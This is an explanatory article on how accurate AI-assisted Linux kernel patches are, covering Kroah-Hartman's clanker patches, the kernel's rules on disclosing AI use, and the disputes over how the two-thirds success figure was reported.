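The most recent of these studies, published in November 2026, tested a different kind of patch. Kernel developers often change the interfaces that drivers depend on, which means the drivers need updating. Yang and colleagues collected 316 such updates from recent kernel releases and asked AI models to make the same changes. In 134 cases the old driver no longer compiled. In the other 182 it still compiled, but kernel developers had moved to a newer way of doing things.

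The researchers compared DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, counting a patch as a strict match if it was identical or provably equivalent to the developer's. The models each matched the developer in 33% to 41% of cases when the old driver no longer compiled, but in only about 3% when it still compiled. A compiler error shows that something is wrong and roughly where. Without one, the model has to detect that a change is needed, and DeepSeek proposed no change in 109 of the 182 cases.

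Strict matching is a harsh standard, because two different patches can both be right. The researchers therefore read all 103 of the DeepSeek patches that compiled but differed from the developer's source code. They accepted 49 as complete and free of new defects. Another 27 introduced bugs, 4 were incomplete and 23 missed the required change entirely. If we add the 59 patches that were identical to the developer's, we can work out how often a DeepSeek patch that compiled was right:

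| DeepSeek Flash | Old driver fails to compile | Old driver still compiles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 134 | 182 | 316 |
| Patches that compiled | 106 | 56 | 162 |
| Identical or accepted | 92 | 16 | 108 |
| Right, as a share of patches that compiled | 87% | 29% | 67% |
| Right, as a share of all tasks | 69% | 9% | 34% |

Exactly two-thirds of the patches that compiled were right, which matches Kroah-Hartman's figure by coincidence. The result doesn't confirm his figure, because the tasks were different and the researchers judged the patches by reading them, without running the drivers. But it does show how much such a figure can depend on which tasks are counted. The same model was right 87% of the time on one kind of task and 29% on the other, so a different mix would have changed the 67%. That figure also leaves out the tasks for which the model produced nothing usable. Across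 all 316 tasks, the success rate was only 34%.

### Why these rates are so far from two-thirds

The 6% and the two-thirds can both be accurate because they measure different things. In the repair studies, researchers choose the bugs, and every bug a tool can't solve lowers its score. Kroah-Hartman's tool selected its own 60 problems, so any harder ones it skipped had no effect on the result.

The bugs in the September survey were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose crashes for which the first human fix had needed revision. In their wider collection, only 21% of the bugs with a traceable patch history needed two or more versions of the fix, so the researchers left out roughly the easiest four-fifths. Kroah-Hartman was most confident about small mistakes in error handling, many of which an experienced developer could probably fix at the first attempt.

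The tool's starting point also matters. When it starts from a crash report, it has a symptom and must work backwards to the cause. When an LLM reads code and notices that a program never checks whether a memory allocation succeeded, it has found the cause directly, and the fix is more or less clear. That is probably the main reason nearly all of the sixty findings could be real and most of the fixes right.

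Tools also do better when somebody else has already worked out the answer. The survey cites FixMorph, a 2021 system that adapts existing fixes to older versions of the kernel and did so correctly for 75% of 350 patches. Kroah-Hartman's podcast experiment lies somewhere in between, because people had already reported the bugs but an LLM still had to devise the fixes.

Different standards for a right fix account for some of the gap, though probably not most of it. CrashFixer produced 5 full repairs and 20 partial ones. Counting the partial ones as right would raise its score from 6% to 31%, still less than half of Kroah-Hartman's rate.

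The mix of problems could easily account for much of the rest. If DeepSeek's rates from the driver study held, about 81% of a batch would be right if 90% of its patches were the easier kind, and about 34% if only 10% were. The sixty patches could therefore have come from a strong tool on fairly varied problems or a weaker tool on very easy ones.

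## What kinds of bugs the patches fixed

Kroah-Hartman doesn't seem to have published the sixty patches or a list of them, so the best clue to what they fixed is his phrase "simple little error conditions".

An error condition occurs when something the program relied on turns out to be false. For example, the program asks for memory and there is none left, or a message arrives shorter than it should be. Well-written code checks for this, abandons the operation and returns an error code. The two main mistakes are forgetting to check, so the program carries on with a bad value, and forgetting to clean up, so the program abandons the operation without freeing the memory it had already taken.

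C makes both mistakes easy. A kernel function that can't allocate memory typically returns NULL, an address that points to nothing, and the compiler doesn't force the programmer to test for it. C doesn't check lengths either. If a program holds a 64-byte message and tries to read byte 500, it may get whatever is at that spot in memory.

LLMs are good at finding these mistakes partly because the kernel contains so much similar code that is correct. On 26 March, the day the interview appeared, Kroah-Hartman again called AI bug-finding pattern matching in a social media discussion started by hanno (2026), and added that LLMs are good at that. When someone asked whether other tools would have found the same bugs, he guessed not, because as far as he knew they hadn't.

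### The clanker machine

The nearest public evidence is a set of patches that Kroah-Hartman began posting on 6 April, 11 days later. Each has a line crediting help from "gregkh_clanker_t1000" or a similar name. "Clanker" is a rude word for a robot, and "t1000" presumably refers to the T-1000 in the Terminator films.

Nothing shows that any of the clanker patches were among the sixty, though the timing would allow it. Slashdot's *Greg Kroah-Hartman Tests New 'Clanker T1000' Fuzzing Tool for Linux Patches* quotes a report by the Linux news site Phoronix that patches for USB, Wi-Fi, LEDs and other parts of the kernel had appeared within 48 hours, so Kroah-Hartman may have had some ready beforehand. But he credited the first of them to "new fuzzing tools", which doesn't sound like a description of a single careless prompt.

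It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing* describes fuzzing as bombarding a program with malformed or random input to see what breaks. The syzbot service finds crashes this way. A fuzzer can make the kernel crash, but it doesn't normally explain the cause or write a fix. An LLM could generate the input, look for weak spots in the code or draft the patch, but it is unclear which of these the clanker does.

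In late April, Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), shared a photo of the clanker's hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel's ‘second-in-command’ uses local AI bot to hunt bugs*, it is a Framework Desktop, a 4.5-litre computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ processor. The processor and its graphics unit can share up to 128 GB of memory, enough to run a fairly large model without a cloud service. Kroah-Hartman hadn't disclosed the software. When people asked which model he was running, he seems to have answered "all of them!" In his August slides, he recommends several programs for running local models, including Llama.cpp, but doesn't link any of them to the clanker.

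Kroah-Hartman told the OpenSSF podcast that he had been getting an LLM to write patches for reported bugs. Tom's Hardware, however, states as fact that the tool doesn't write code and that he writes the fixes himself. It's FOSS offers the same idea as a guess, and Tom's Hardware is probably guessing too. The label "Assisted-by" would fit whether he or the tool wrote the code. He does appear to have written at least some of the changelogs, since two of the first three contain misspellings such as "recieved" and "overrunse", which LLMs rarely produce.

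The clanker patches can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Kroah-Hartman presumably posted only the ones he thought worth sending. The label also doesn't identify all his AI-assisted work. He spelled it two ways, and Phoronix noticed a second, rarer label, according to an extract LinuxBot posted in *gkh_clanker_t1000 & gkh_clanker_2000 Continue Uncovering Linux Kernel Bugs*. Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that in October the kernel project dropped its requirement to label AI-assisted patches, so later ones may be harder to identify.

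### Three fixes to the file server

The first three clanker patches were for ksmbd, the part of the kernel that lets a Linux machine share files over a network using SMB, the protocol Windows uses. In the covering email, Kroah-Hartman (2026, *ksmbd*) said he chose this code only because it was easy to set up and test with virtual machines. Together the patches add nine lines and remove two. All three deal with an "untrusted" client, a computer that connects to the server and may send it anything.

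The first concerns extended attributes, which are named pieces of data attached to a file. A client that wants to read one sends its name and the length of the name. ksmbd used that length when comparing names, without checking that the client had sent that many bytes. A client could send a four-letter name, give its length as 200, and make the server compare whatever came next in memory. Kroah-Hartman warned that this might slowly leak leftover memory contents to the client. His fix calculates how long the request should be and returns an error if it is shorter.

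The second bug is worth following in the code, because the whole fix is one extra condition. SMB permissions list who may do what to a file. Each entry names a user or group by a security identifier, which includes a series of numbers. One special identifier has the numbers 88 and 3, followed by a third number that holds the file's Unix permissions. In simplified form, the old code was:

```c
if (compare_sids(sid, nfs_mode_sid) == 0)
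        mode = sid->sub_auth[2];
```

The function `compare_sids` returns 0 when two identifiers match. It compares only as many numbers as both identifiers have, and the reference identifier has just two, 88 and 3. If a client sends an identifier with only those two numbers, it counts as a match, and the code then reads `sub_auth[2]`, the third number (C counts from zero), which the client never sent.

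When that entry comes last in the list, the read goes past the end of the data. ksmbd then takes the lowest nine bits of whatever is there and applies them as the file's permissions, according to Kroah-Hartman. If all nine happened to be ones, every user could read, change and run the file. The new code checks the count first:

```c
if (sid->num_subauth >= 3 &&
    compare_sids(sid, nfs_mode_sid) == 0)
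        mode = sid->sub_auth[2];
```

C evaluates the left side of `&&` first and skips the right side if the left is false. If an identifier has only two numbers, the first test fails and the code never tries to read a third. Identifiers with three numbers work as before.

The patch changed only the server. The kernel's SMB client, which connects to other machines' file servers, had the same bug in a function of the same name. In *smb*, Bommarito sent a separate one-line patch to fix the client.

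The third bug is a memory leak. When a client starts to log in, it sends a message in several parts, and ksmbd copies one of them, a token, into newly allocated memory before decoding the parts that follow. If a later part is malformed, decoding fails and ksmbd marks the connection as not using this login method. The cleanup code freed the token only for connections that did use the method, so the memory was never released. Kroah-Hartman pointed out that this happens before the client authenticates. Anyone able to connect could therefore send the malformed message repeatedly and slowly use up the server's memory.

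His fix removes the unnecessary condition. It also frees the token when the connection closes, in case another code path doesn't. This doesn't free the same memory twice, which would be a bug, because the first cleanup sets the pointer to NULL and the kernel's `kfree` function ignores NULL.

Kroah-Hartman told reviewers that the patches had passed his "very limited testing", but he also wrote "please don't trust them at all" and asked reviewers to verify that he wasn't making it all up. The ksmbd maintainer, Namjae Jeon, replied that he had applied all three. The mainline commit of the second patch contains Kroah-Hartman's code exactly as he first posted it.

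### Later patches

Many of the later clanker patches deal with data from a device attached to the machine. One fixed an Xbox controller driver that finds the state of the Share button by counting back 26 or 18 bytes from the end of each message, depending on the model. If a faulty controller sends only five bytes, counting back 26 gives a position of −21. The driver stores the length as an unsigned 32-bit number, which can't be negative, so the result wraps round to 2³² − 21 and the driver looks for the button about 4 GiB past the start of a 64-byte buffer.

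Kroah-Hartman (2026) writes in *Input* that when a message was too short, the kernel would either crash or report a stray bit of its own memory as a button press. His patch skipped the read in that case. Dmitry Torokhov, who maintains the input drivers, thanked him for the report but committed a different fix.

Torokhov applied a clanker patch for a USB touchscreen driver. According to the changelog Torokhov quoted in *Input*, a screen that reports a false length could make the driver read about 64 KiB too far into memory. Some of that extra memory would then be passed to ordinary programs as touch positions.

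Another patch changed the shared code for keyboards, mice and similar devices. Each device reports the width of its data fields in bits, and the kernel accepted widths of up to 256. But the function that prepares outgoing data uses the width to shift a 32-bit number, and C doesn't define the result of shifting such a number by 32 places or more. The matching function for incoming data already capped the width at 32, and Kroah-Hartman added the same cap to the other function. He guessed that syzbot couldn't yet fuzz a device in this way. A pattern-matching LLM should be good at finding such a bug, because the correct version is already in the code.

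The clearest example of an unchecked return value is in a driver that loads firmware onto a USB Type-C controller. The driver searches the firmware file for a colon. If there isn't one, the search returns NULL. The driver didn't check for that and continued searching from address 1, causing what Kroah-Hartman called "a wonderful crash". The patch makes the driver return an error when the first search finds nothing.

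On 13 May he posted eight more patches for USB Type-C, the connector whose two ends negotiate power and video. Several check a number that comes from outside the kernel. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *usb*, explained that a wrong count in the DisplayPort code could make the kernel read leftover data from its stack, where functions keep temporary variables, and send it elsewhere. He also said that a wrong count in the code that identifies a newly connected device could make the kernel go past the end of a fixed array and leak data.

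The first patch in that series fixed a bug that could occur even when no number was wrong. The driver copied a message into a 30-byte structure one byte at a time, but each step wrote four bytes, the last three of them zeros. Normally the next steps overwrote the zeros. At the end of a full 30-byte message there was no next step, so, as Kroah-Hartman worked out in *usb*, three zeros landed beyond the structure.

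The last patch in the series may have been redundant. The Type-C controller reports events with a connector number from 0 to 127, and the kernel used that number to choose an array entry without checking that the machine had that many connectors. Kroah-Hartman added the check, but Rebello (2026) had sent a check on the same number two months earlier, and Kroah-Hartman himself committed it. Rebello's check runs when the notification arrives from the hardware, so that bad numbers go no further.

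If Rebello's check was already in the code that the clanker examined, the new check was at most a precaution. Robinson had warned at KubeCon that AI tools report bugs that someone has already fixed. Kroah-Hartman might also have had this sort of case in mind when he spoke of a "relatively real problem", where one function lacks a check that another function makes unnecessary.

These patches fit the phrase "simple little error conditions", and most are tiny. The DisplayPort fix adds two lines, and the fix for the three stray zeros changes 13. They look much easier than the syzbot crashes, of which the best repair agent fixed about 6%. Kroah-Hartman may have favoured small fixes because he could check them quickly, so the clanker may have produced harder ones that he left out.

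Press reports name other parts of the kernel. Tom's Hardware lists sound, the Nouveau graphics driver and io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data. Phoronix mentions the F2FS file system and LoongArch, a Chinese processor design. These lists show how widely Kroah-Hartman was looking, but they don't describe the bugs in each part.

### Ordinary bugs and security bugs

Nearly all of these bugs involve bad input, but kernel developers treat only some of them as security bugs. They decide mostly by who can supply the input and what that person could do with it.

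Most bugs that people report to the security team are ordinary ones. In the May 2026 documentation, Tarreau attributed this to reporters not knowing what the kernel is meant to protect against. He said he added the section because automated tools were increasing the number of security reports (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, 2026). About a week later, Torvalds complained in an announcement that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). People were spending their time forwarding reports to the right developer or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

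Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* sets out which attackers the kernel should resist. A user without special privileges shouldn't be able to read another user's private data, alter the kernel's memory or bring the machine down. A bug that lets them do so is a security bug. If an attacker needs to have that power already, the bug is an ordinary one. Applied to the clanker patches, the test gives roughly these results:

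| Bug | Who can trigger it | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| ksmbd: token never freed | Anyone who can connect, without logging in | Security |
| ksmbd: missing third number | A client that can set a file's permissions | Probably security |
| ksmbd: unchecked name length | A client that can ask for an attribute | Arguable |
| Type-C firmware loader crash | Only root, the administrator account | Ordinary |
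| Xbox controller, touchscreen and keyboard code | A device that breaks its specification | Ordinary |

A slow memory leak in ksmbd matters much more than the crash in the firmware loader, because a stranger on the network can cause the leak. To cause the crash, an attacker would need root access to put a crafted file among the system's firmware and start the update, and someone with root access can switch the machine off anyway. Readers therefore can't judge from the phrase "simple little error conditions" how dangerous the sixty bugs were.

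The name-length bug is arguable because the threat model excludes leaks of small scraps of memory that an attacker can't choose. But the vulnerability database OSV's *CVE-2026-31612* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-31611* (2026) gives the third-number bug 8.6. Kroah-Hartman had called the ksmbd bugs "minor problems". Both scores assume that the attacker needs no privileges, but only the changelog for the token bug mentions an attack before login. That bug also has a CVE number (NVD, *CVE-2026-31610 Detail*), but a CVE number alone is weak evidence of danger because the kernel project assigns so many.

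The treatment of devices is more open to dispute. Under the threat model, a bug that needs a fake USB device counts as an ordinary bug unless the driver's documentation promises protection against hostile input. The same goes for a bug that needs a maliciously crafted disk image, because mounting a disk is the administrator's job. Someone who runs cash machines with exposed USB ports could reasonably disagree, and Kroah-Hartman himself refers to a "broken/malicious device" in his DisplayPort changelog. According to the threat model, Linux distributions have threat models of their own, and people should report ordinary bugs so that developers can fix them. Kroah-Hartman marked nearly all of these patches for the stable kernels.

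LLMs seem to be worse at telling whether a bug is a security issue than at finding bugs. A developer of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines, wrote in the discussion hanno started that the quality of AI reports had "skyrocketed" late in 2025. But he said that LLMs couldn't understand complicated security models, so they often reported real bugs that weren't security issues. hanno replied that people have the same trouble, and that deciding what counts as a security issue is partly a value judgement, since a harmless bug may become useful to an attacker who combines it with another. For some of these cases, the threat model's rule is that a bug is a weakness and not a vulnerability if it lets an attacker break one protection only after breaking another.

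Kroah-Hartman's August rule for drivers/staging shows how loosely developers can still use the term "security bug". Posting as gregkh, he said he would refuse LLM patches there unless they fixed a security bug and the sender could prove the fix by testing it on the actual hardware. But the threat model doesn't count bugs in staging drivers as vulnerabilities. Read literally, the two rules would bar every LLM patch to drivers/staging, so he presumably meant serious bugs that someone could exploit in practice.

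## What a right fix still needs before it can be merged

A correct fix can be merged only if it changes no more than necessary, comes with an explanation and test results, and has a named person who takes responsibility for it. Kroah-Hartman never said how many of the sixty patches met that standard.

### One fix, step by step

Suppose an LLM has just proposed one of the ksmbd fixes, a single extra condition that stops the file server from reading a number the client never sent.

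The submitter first has to remove everything else the tool changed. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, a long-standing kernel maintainer, wrote in July 2026 that bad "vibe-coding" patches, which people get from an AI and send on unchanged, are usually easy to spot because they come with useless comments, randomly renamed variables and needless rewrites. The fix itself may still be correct, but a reviewer must check every changed line, and one good line is harder to judge inside a 40-line patch.

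The fix also has to be in the right place. If the function that compares identifiers instead rejected pairs of different lengths, a client's two-number identifier would still match the reference identifier, which has only two numbers, and cause the bad read. Ordinary three-number identifiers would no longer match, so ksmbd would ignore the file permissions they hold.

The fix next needs a changelog, which has to explain what the client can send, what the server then reads and why checking the count is enough. The changelog should also have a "Fixes:" tag, which helps other developers work out which releases need the fix. LLMs write fluent changelogs, though Chehab compared their style to that of "a former literature professor" in a first programming job. A more serious risk is that the changelog describes a danger nobody has confirmed.

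Testing the fix takes more thought than writing it did. The tester needs a client that sends only two of the three numbers. An ordinary client sends all three, so using one to copy a few files to the server wouldn't test the fix. The tester should also confirm that ordinary identifiers still work.

By September 2026, the Linux kernel's documentation included a procedure for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to write a reproducer for any bug that isn't trivial. It must then build and test the fix, and if the fix fails, drop it and try another. The result must add no compiler warnings and pass the kernel's style-checking script. If there is no reproducer, the assistant may repeat its full analysis instead, which is a weaker check because the same tool could make the same mistake twice. It must also state plainly what it couldn't test.

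The procedure rests on the optimistic assumption that an AI able to find a bug can fix it "except in a few very rare cases". That seems inconsistent with the wrong fixes among the sixty. Retries may explain the difference, since Kroah-Hartman's tool, as far as anyone knows, gave one answer per problem without testing it.

A person must then sign off on the patch, since an AI can't. Someone who knows no C could copy the extra condition from a chatbot and have a correct fix, but couldn't explain to a reviewer why the code checks for three numbers instead of two. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, people who can't defend a change shouldn't submit it.

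### What reviewers object to

The patch now goes to a mailing list. Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Developers*, studied about ten years of reviews on the memory-management list, where traffic grew from 17,108 emails in 2015 to 49,855 in 2025. They took 20 replies at random from each year and classified each by its main subject:

| Main subject of the reply | Share of replies |
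|---|---|
| Design, including trade-offs and corner cases | 40.0% |
| Style, including documentation and coding conventions | 11.8% |
| Bugs and security | 8.2% |
| Results from automatic tools | 7.3% |
| Other, such as copying in someone left off the email | 32.7% |

Reviewers commented on design almost five times as often as on bugs, so a patch can do what its author intended and still meet objections.

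But the categories overlap. The researchers' example of design feedback is a reviewer explaining that a certain memory barrier, which keeps memory operations in order, works only with some kinds of atomic operation. Many programmers would call using it with the wrong kind a bug. The sample is also small, at about 220 replies, and covers new features as well as fixes. A one-line check in ksmbd gives reviewers much less to dispute than a new feature does.

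Many patches get no reply. In a closer look at 2024, Lin and colleagues found that 53.2% of 1,633 patches had received no review, and that maintainers had responded to only 23.2%. Yet nearly 70% of the discussion threads got a first reply within five hours. The gap may be partly because reviewers answer a series of patches as a whole, or comment on one patch and leave the rest.

During a January 2026 discussion under Hansen, in *[PATCH] [v3] Documentation*, Lorenzo Stoakes wrote that the memory-management developers merge patches unless someone objects, so he worried that a flood of AI-written patches would cause real problems there. This practice also means that a second expert hasn't always read a merged patch closely.

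The last decision is whether the fix belongs in the stable kernels. The ksmbd change is far below the 100-line limit and fixes a bug that a client can trigger, so the case for including it is strong. LWN reported in 2025 that stable maintenance involves reviewing around 100 patches a day. If Kroah-Hartman's figure of 35 accepted fixes a day is comparable, about a third of the candidates get in.

### The rules on AI help

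Two documents cover AI-assisted patches. Dave Hansen, a developer at Intel, prepared the guidelines for tool-generated content on behalf of the Technical Advisory Board, a committee of kernel developers. The guidelines entered the kernel documentation on 20 January, according to its change history (Linux kernel documentation, 2026).

The guidelines apply when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a patch or its changelog. Spelling corrections, simple renaming and reformatting don't count. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a short prompt produced most of the code, they should include it. Anyone submitting the sixty patches would therefore have been expected to include Kroah-Hartman's "really stupid prompt", which he never quoted in full.

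Under the kernel's guidelines, maintainers may treat an AI-written patch like any other, ask for more testing, review it after human-written work or reject it outright. Stoakes thought an early draft of the guidelines was too weak. He argued that LLMs were not just another tool, because they let someone with almost no knowledge produce and send a complete patch. Hansen replied that the existing rules were working for now. He later added text, close to what Stoakes had proposed, that entitles maintainers to reject work without a detailed review if the sender can't defend it. Stoakes then added his name to the guidelines as a reviewer.

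The other document, on AI coding assistants, came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin promised to write down what the meeting had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it. The document shipped with Linux 7.0. It introduced an "Assisted-by" tag, which originally had to name the AI tool and the exact model version. A later addition to the guide for authors, proposed in *[PATCH] docs*, warned that omitting the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

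### The dispute over the tag

On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the Assisted-by tag had turned the kernel's permanent record of changes into free advertising for AI companies. He also thought it was useless, since most people outside the core group of contributors didn't disclose their use of AI. He would have preferred to abolish disclosure, but offered "Assisted-by: LLM", with no product name, as a compromise. The next day he suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rule.

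Jeff Layton went further and sent a patch deleting the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer, remembered two original purposes for the rule. Developers could find the code a particular model had helped to write if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. He didn't know whether either use would ever be needed, and thought the project should enforce the rule or drop it.

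Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the tag. "No, please do not do this", he told Layton, because it was already useful for many patches in the areas he looked after. He didn't care about the advertising, and suggested that people make up a name, as he had for his clanker. He didn't care about statistics either, and wrote in a later reply that he needed a signal to help him decide "how do I review this patch".

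Stoakes also defended disclosure, but agreed that naming the model was unnecessary. He worried most that people can generate more code than the few reviewers can read, which he called an existential issue. He answered the objection that dishonest people would lie by saying that, in his experience, many contributors did add the tag after a surge of AI-written code in memory management, and that having a written rule to point to helped with the rest.

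Chehab saw no more reason to credit an LLM than a compiler or a search engine. He cared whether the patch met his standards, and proposed requiring a human to write each patch, or to review and modify it. His argument is strongest for a small fix that a reviewer can check completely. For a large patch, it helps to know whether anyone thought through the parts the reviewer can't check, and an LLM can produce code that looks careful even when nobody has.

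On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed Brauner's shorter tag, which then went into the documentation. He was nervous about setting policy without a consensus, and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

The compromise lasted less than three months. In October, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported that maintainers had stopped requiring contributors to declare LLM use. According to a more precise LWN passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the tag requirement "will be removed", but maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. The suggestion was to explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the change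 as a proposal on 16 October.

A cover letter would give Kroah-Hartman his signal when he reviews a patch. It does much less for Corbet's two purposes, because it doesn't normally become part of the kernel's changelog. LPAR, a critic of the decision, objects that developers who later find a serious defect can't easily tell whether an LLM wrote the code.

### Why nobody can calculate an acceptance rate

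An acceptance rate for AI patches would be the number merged divided by the number sent. The tags can't supply either number.

The number of tagged changes has risen steeply. LWN counted 31 in Linux 7.0, with another 105 waiting to go into 7.1. Corbet found 706 in the first test release of 7.2, about 5% of the 13,412 changes reported in LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. Some of the rise must come from people learning about the tagging rule, since Corbet found that ignorance was one of the main reasons for missing tags. When he asked documentation contributors where their work had come from, they tended to admit using AI, apologise and use the tag afterwards.

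Missing tags make the count of merged AI patches too low. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* makes the same point, but wrongly suggests that someone who cleans up generated code by hand doesn't need to disclose it. The guidelines list that as a case to disclose.

The count can also be too high, because a tag doesn't mean an LLM wrote the fix. In the July discussion, David Hildenbrand, another memory-management developer, joked that the same label could cover translating a commit message or writing "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the developers' tools, had his agent add notes such as "design, codegen, tests" to the tag. Such notes would help separate the cases, but the rules never required them.

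The number of patches sent is even harder to count because it should include those that reviewers rejected or ignored, which never reach the kernel's permanent record. Someone could search the mailing lists for them, but would have to count multiple versions of the same patch only once and would still miss untagged patches.

Calculating the acceptance rate from tagged patches alone would also be unreliable. If Brauner is right that core contributors disclose more often than others, the tagged patches will come disproportionately from people who know how to get a patch accepted. In an invented example, core contributors send 200 AI patches, tag 90% of them and get 80% merged, while everyone else sends 800, tags 20% and gets 30% merged. The true acceptance rate is 40%, but among tagged patches it is about 56%. The tagged rate will be too high whenever the more successful group also tags more.

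Even a perfect acceptance rate wouldn't measure how many fixes are correct. Maintainers reject correct fixes because they are badly explained or because someone else submitted one first, and they sometimes merge incorrect ones.

### The merged clanker patches

The best public evidence that AI-assisted fixes get accepted comes from Kroah-Hartman's own work. Press coverage in late April reported that nearly two dozen clanker patches were merged between 7 and 26 April, or roughly one a day.

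This count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has reported how many fixes the clanker suggested, how many Kroah-Hartman threw away, or how many he had sent by 26 April that were still awaiting a decision. The acceptance rate for the patches he sent was probably high but below 100%, since the maintainer of the input drivers replaced his Xbox controller fix with a different one.

His selection matters because an expert can greatly improve a batch of patches without the tool getting any better. Take the sixty, with 40 right and 20 wrong. Suppose an expert recognises 90% of the right fixes and lets through only 10% of the wrong ones, while a beginner also keeps 90% of the right fixes but lets through 70% of the wrong ones:

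| Who chooses what to send | Right fixes sent | Wrong fixes sent | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so everything goes | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Beginner | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| Expert | 36 | 2 | 95% |

These recognition rates are made up too, but a gap like this is plausible. A maintainer who receives only the expert's 38 patches could reasonably conclude that AI fixes are nearly always right, while one who receives all 60 would find mistakes in a third of them.

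Besides selecting patches, Kroah-Hartman tests them, knows which maintainer to send them to, and can write a changelog that other kernel developers will accept. The merged patches are therefore good evidence that his tool can help an expert fix real bugs, but poor evidence of how a beginner would fare with it. The label has become less useful for tracking his work because other contributors were also using it by August, according to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*.

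### The rule for staging drivers

In one part of the kernel, even a correct fix with a good changelog may now be unwelcome if an LLM wrote it. In August 2026, Kroah-Hartman announced that he was rejecting LLM-generated patches to drivers/staging after what he called an "onslaught" of them. He made an exception only for security fixes that the sender had tested on the actual hardware.

In his notice, he complained about wrong and harmful LLM results, but his main reason was teaching. Newcomers use the simple cleanups in staging to learn how kernel development works. A beginner who tidies up one function also practises writing a changelog, answering a reviewer and sending a corrected version, and this practice matters more than the cleaner code. An LLM could quickly finish hundreds of these cleanups and leave none for beginners.

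It's FOSS explains that, before the LLM rule, the project already turned away bulk coding-style fixes from automatic tools in staging for the same reason. Kroah-Hartman also warned people against hiding their use of AI, which he said was "VERY obvious". He can't count the cases he misses, though, so that may be true only of the patches he catches.

The rule covers one directory and falls within the discretion that the guidelines give every maintainer. It isn't a general ban on AI-written patches. Kroah-Hartman had been sending AI-assisted fixes to other parts of the kernel since April, and Torvalds had recently told critics that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects".

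## How the figure was retold and disputed

Within days of the interview, some websites treated Kroah-Hartman's single experiment as a measurement of AI patches in general. The blurb for AI Beat's *Something Happened a Month Ago* describes an "overnight quality shift in AI-generated Linux kernel patches", from obvious garbage to about two-thirds correct.

The garbage Kroah-Hartman described was the bug reports that other people had sent to the security team in 2025, while the two-thirds figure came from his own prompt. He hadn't described any such shift, and he gave no earlier success rate for AI patches, so nobody can tell how much they had improved. Anyone who read only the blurb would think that two in three AI patches sent to the kernel were correct.

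The full AI Beat article (2026) is more careful, presenting the 60 patches as one experiment and keeping Kroah-Hartman's remark that even the wrong ones pointed to relatively real problems. But the site added that two-thirds was "roughly the pass rate you'd expect from a junior engineer" in an unfamiliar part of the code, and cited no data on junior engineers. The comparison also omits that after review, a junior engineer can answer questions about a bad patch and will probably avoid the same mistake next time, while an AI tool may repeat it until someone changes the model or the prompt.

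gentic.news' *Linux Kernel Maintainer Linus Torvalds Reports AI-Generated Bug Reports* (2026), published on 29 March, credited the remarks to Torvalds and placed them at the Open Source Summit. The site labels the article as AI-generated, and the text describes The Register's report as "relayed via social media". The tool may have seen only a post about a "Linux kernel maintainer" and supplied the most famous name. The mistake makes the claim sound stronger, because Torvalds has the final say over mainline. The article also has him describing "correct patches that can be accepted into the mainline kernel", which goes well beyond what Kroah-Hartman said about his experiment.

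Established outlets were more accurate, though they tended to omit the caveat. PC Gamer quoted the full sentence containing the numbers and said AI had become useful for security reports, "not necessarily for coding". But it left out The Register's line about human cleanup and better changelogs, so a reader could take "right" to mean finished. A blog post from May, *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org*, also gave the correct numbers but didn't mention the cleanup.

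Kroah-Hartman's more pessimistic August estimate changed in a similar way when it was retold. He wrote that at least a third of LLM "results" were wrong or harmful, but an anonymous commenter on a discussion site repeated this as a third of patches.

### What readers argued about

Most people who argued about the figure accepted it. They disagreed about whether a tool that is wrong a third of the time is worth using.

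Under the Slashdot story, a pseudonymous reader called LainTouko made a good case that LLMs, though unreliable, don't need to be reliable when they only suggest that something may be a problem, because a person can say "no". The reader added that the trouble starts when people begin to trust them.

That argument fits Kroah-Hartman's experiment well. He had asked for the patches, knew the code, and could delete the 20 bad ones before anyone else saw them. Even Lorenzo Stoakes, the memory-management developer who had pushed for stricter rules on AI patches, partly agrees. In a social media post, he called AI tools a potential "huge force multiplier", provided an experienced person checks the output, people accept the tools' limits and everybody is honest. He saw much less value in using them to write patches like the ones under discussion than in using them to review code and find bugs.

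Other readers thought the error rate was too high for such important software. One, keltor, called AI a valid tool but said, "I still have to basically check everything". A bad kernel patch can crash a machine or destroy files, and even a small fix carries some risk. In May, Torvalds told developers sending minor fixes late in a release cycle that a "low chance is still not zero chance", TechSpot reported. He wanted them to look for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) and leave non-critical fixes for old bugs until later.

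A made-up example shows why he would worry about fixes that are nearly always safe. If a release candidate (a test version of the next kernel) contains 400 fixes, and each has a 1% chance of breaking something, we should expect about four new problems, and the chance of having none is less than 2%.

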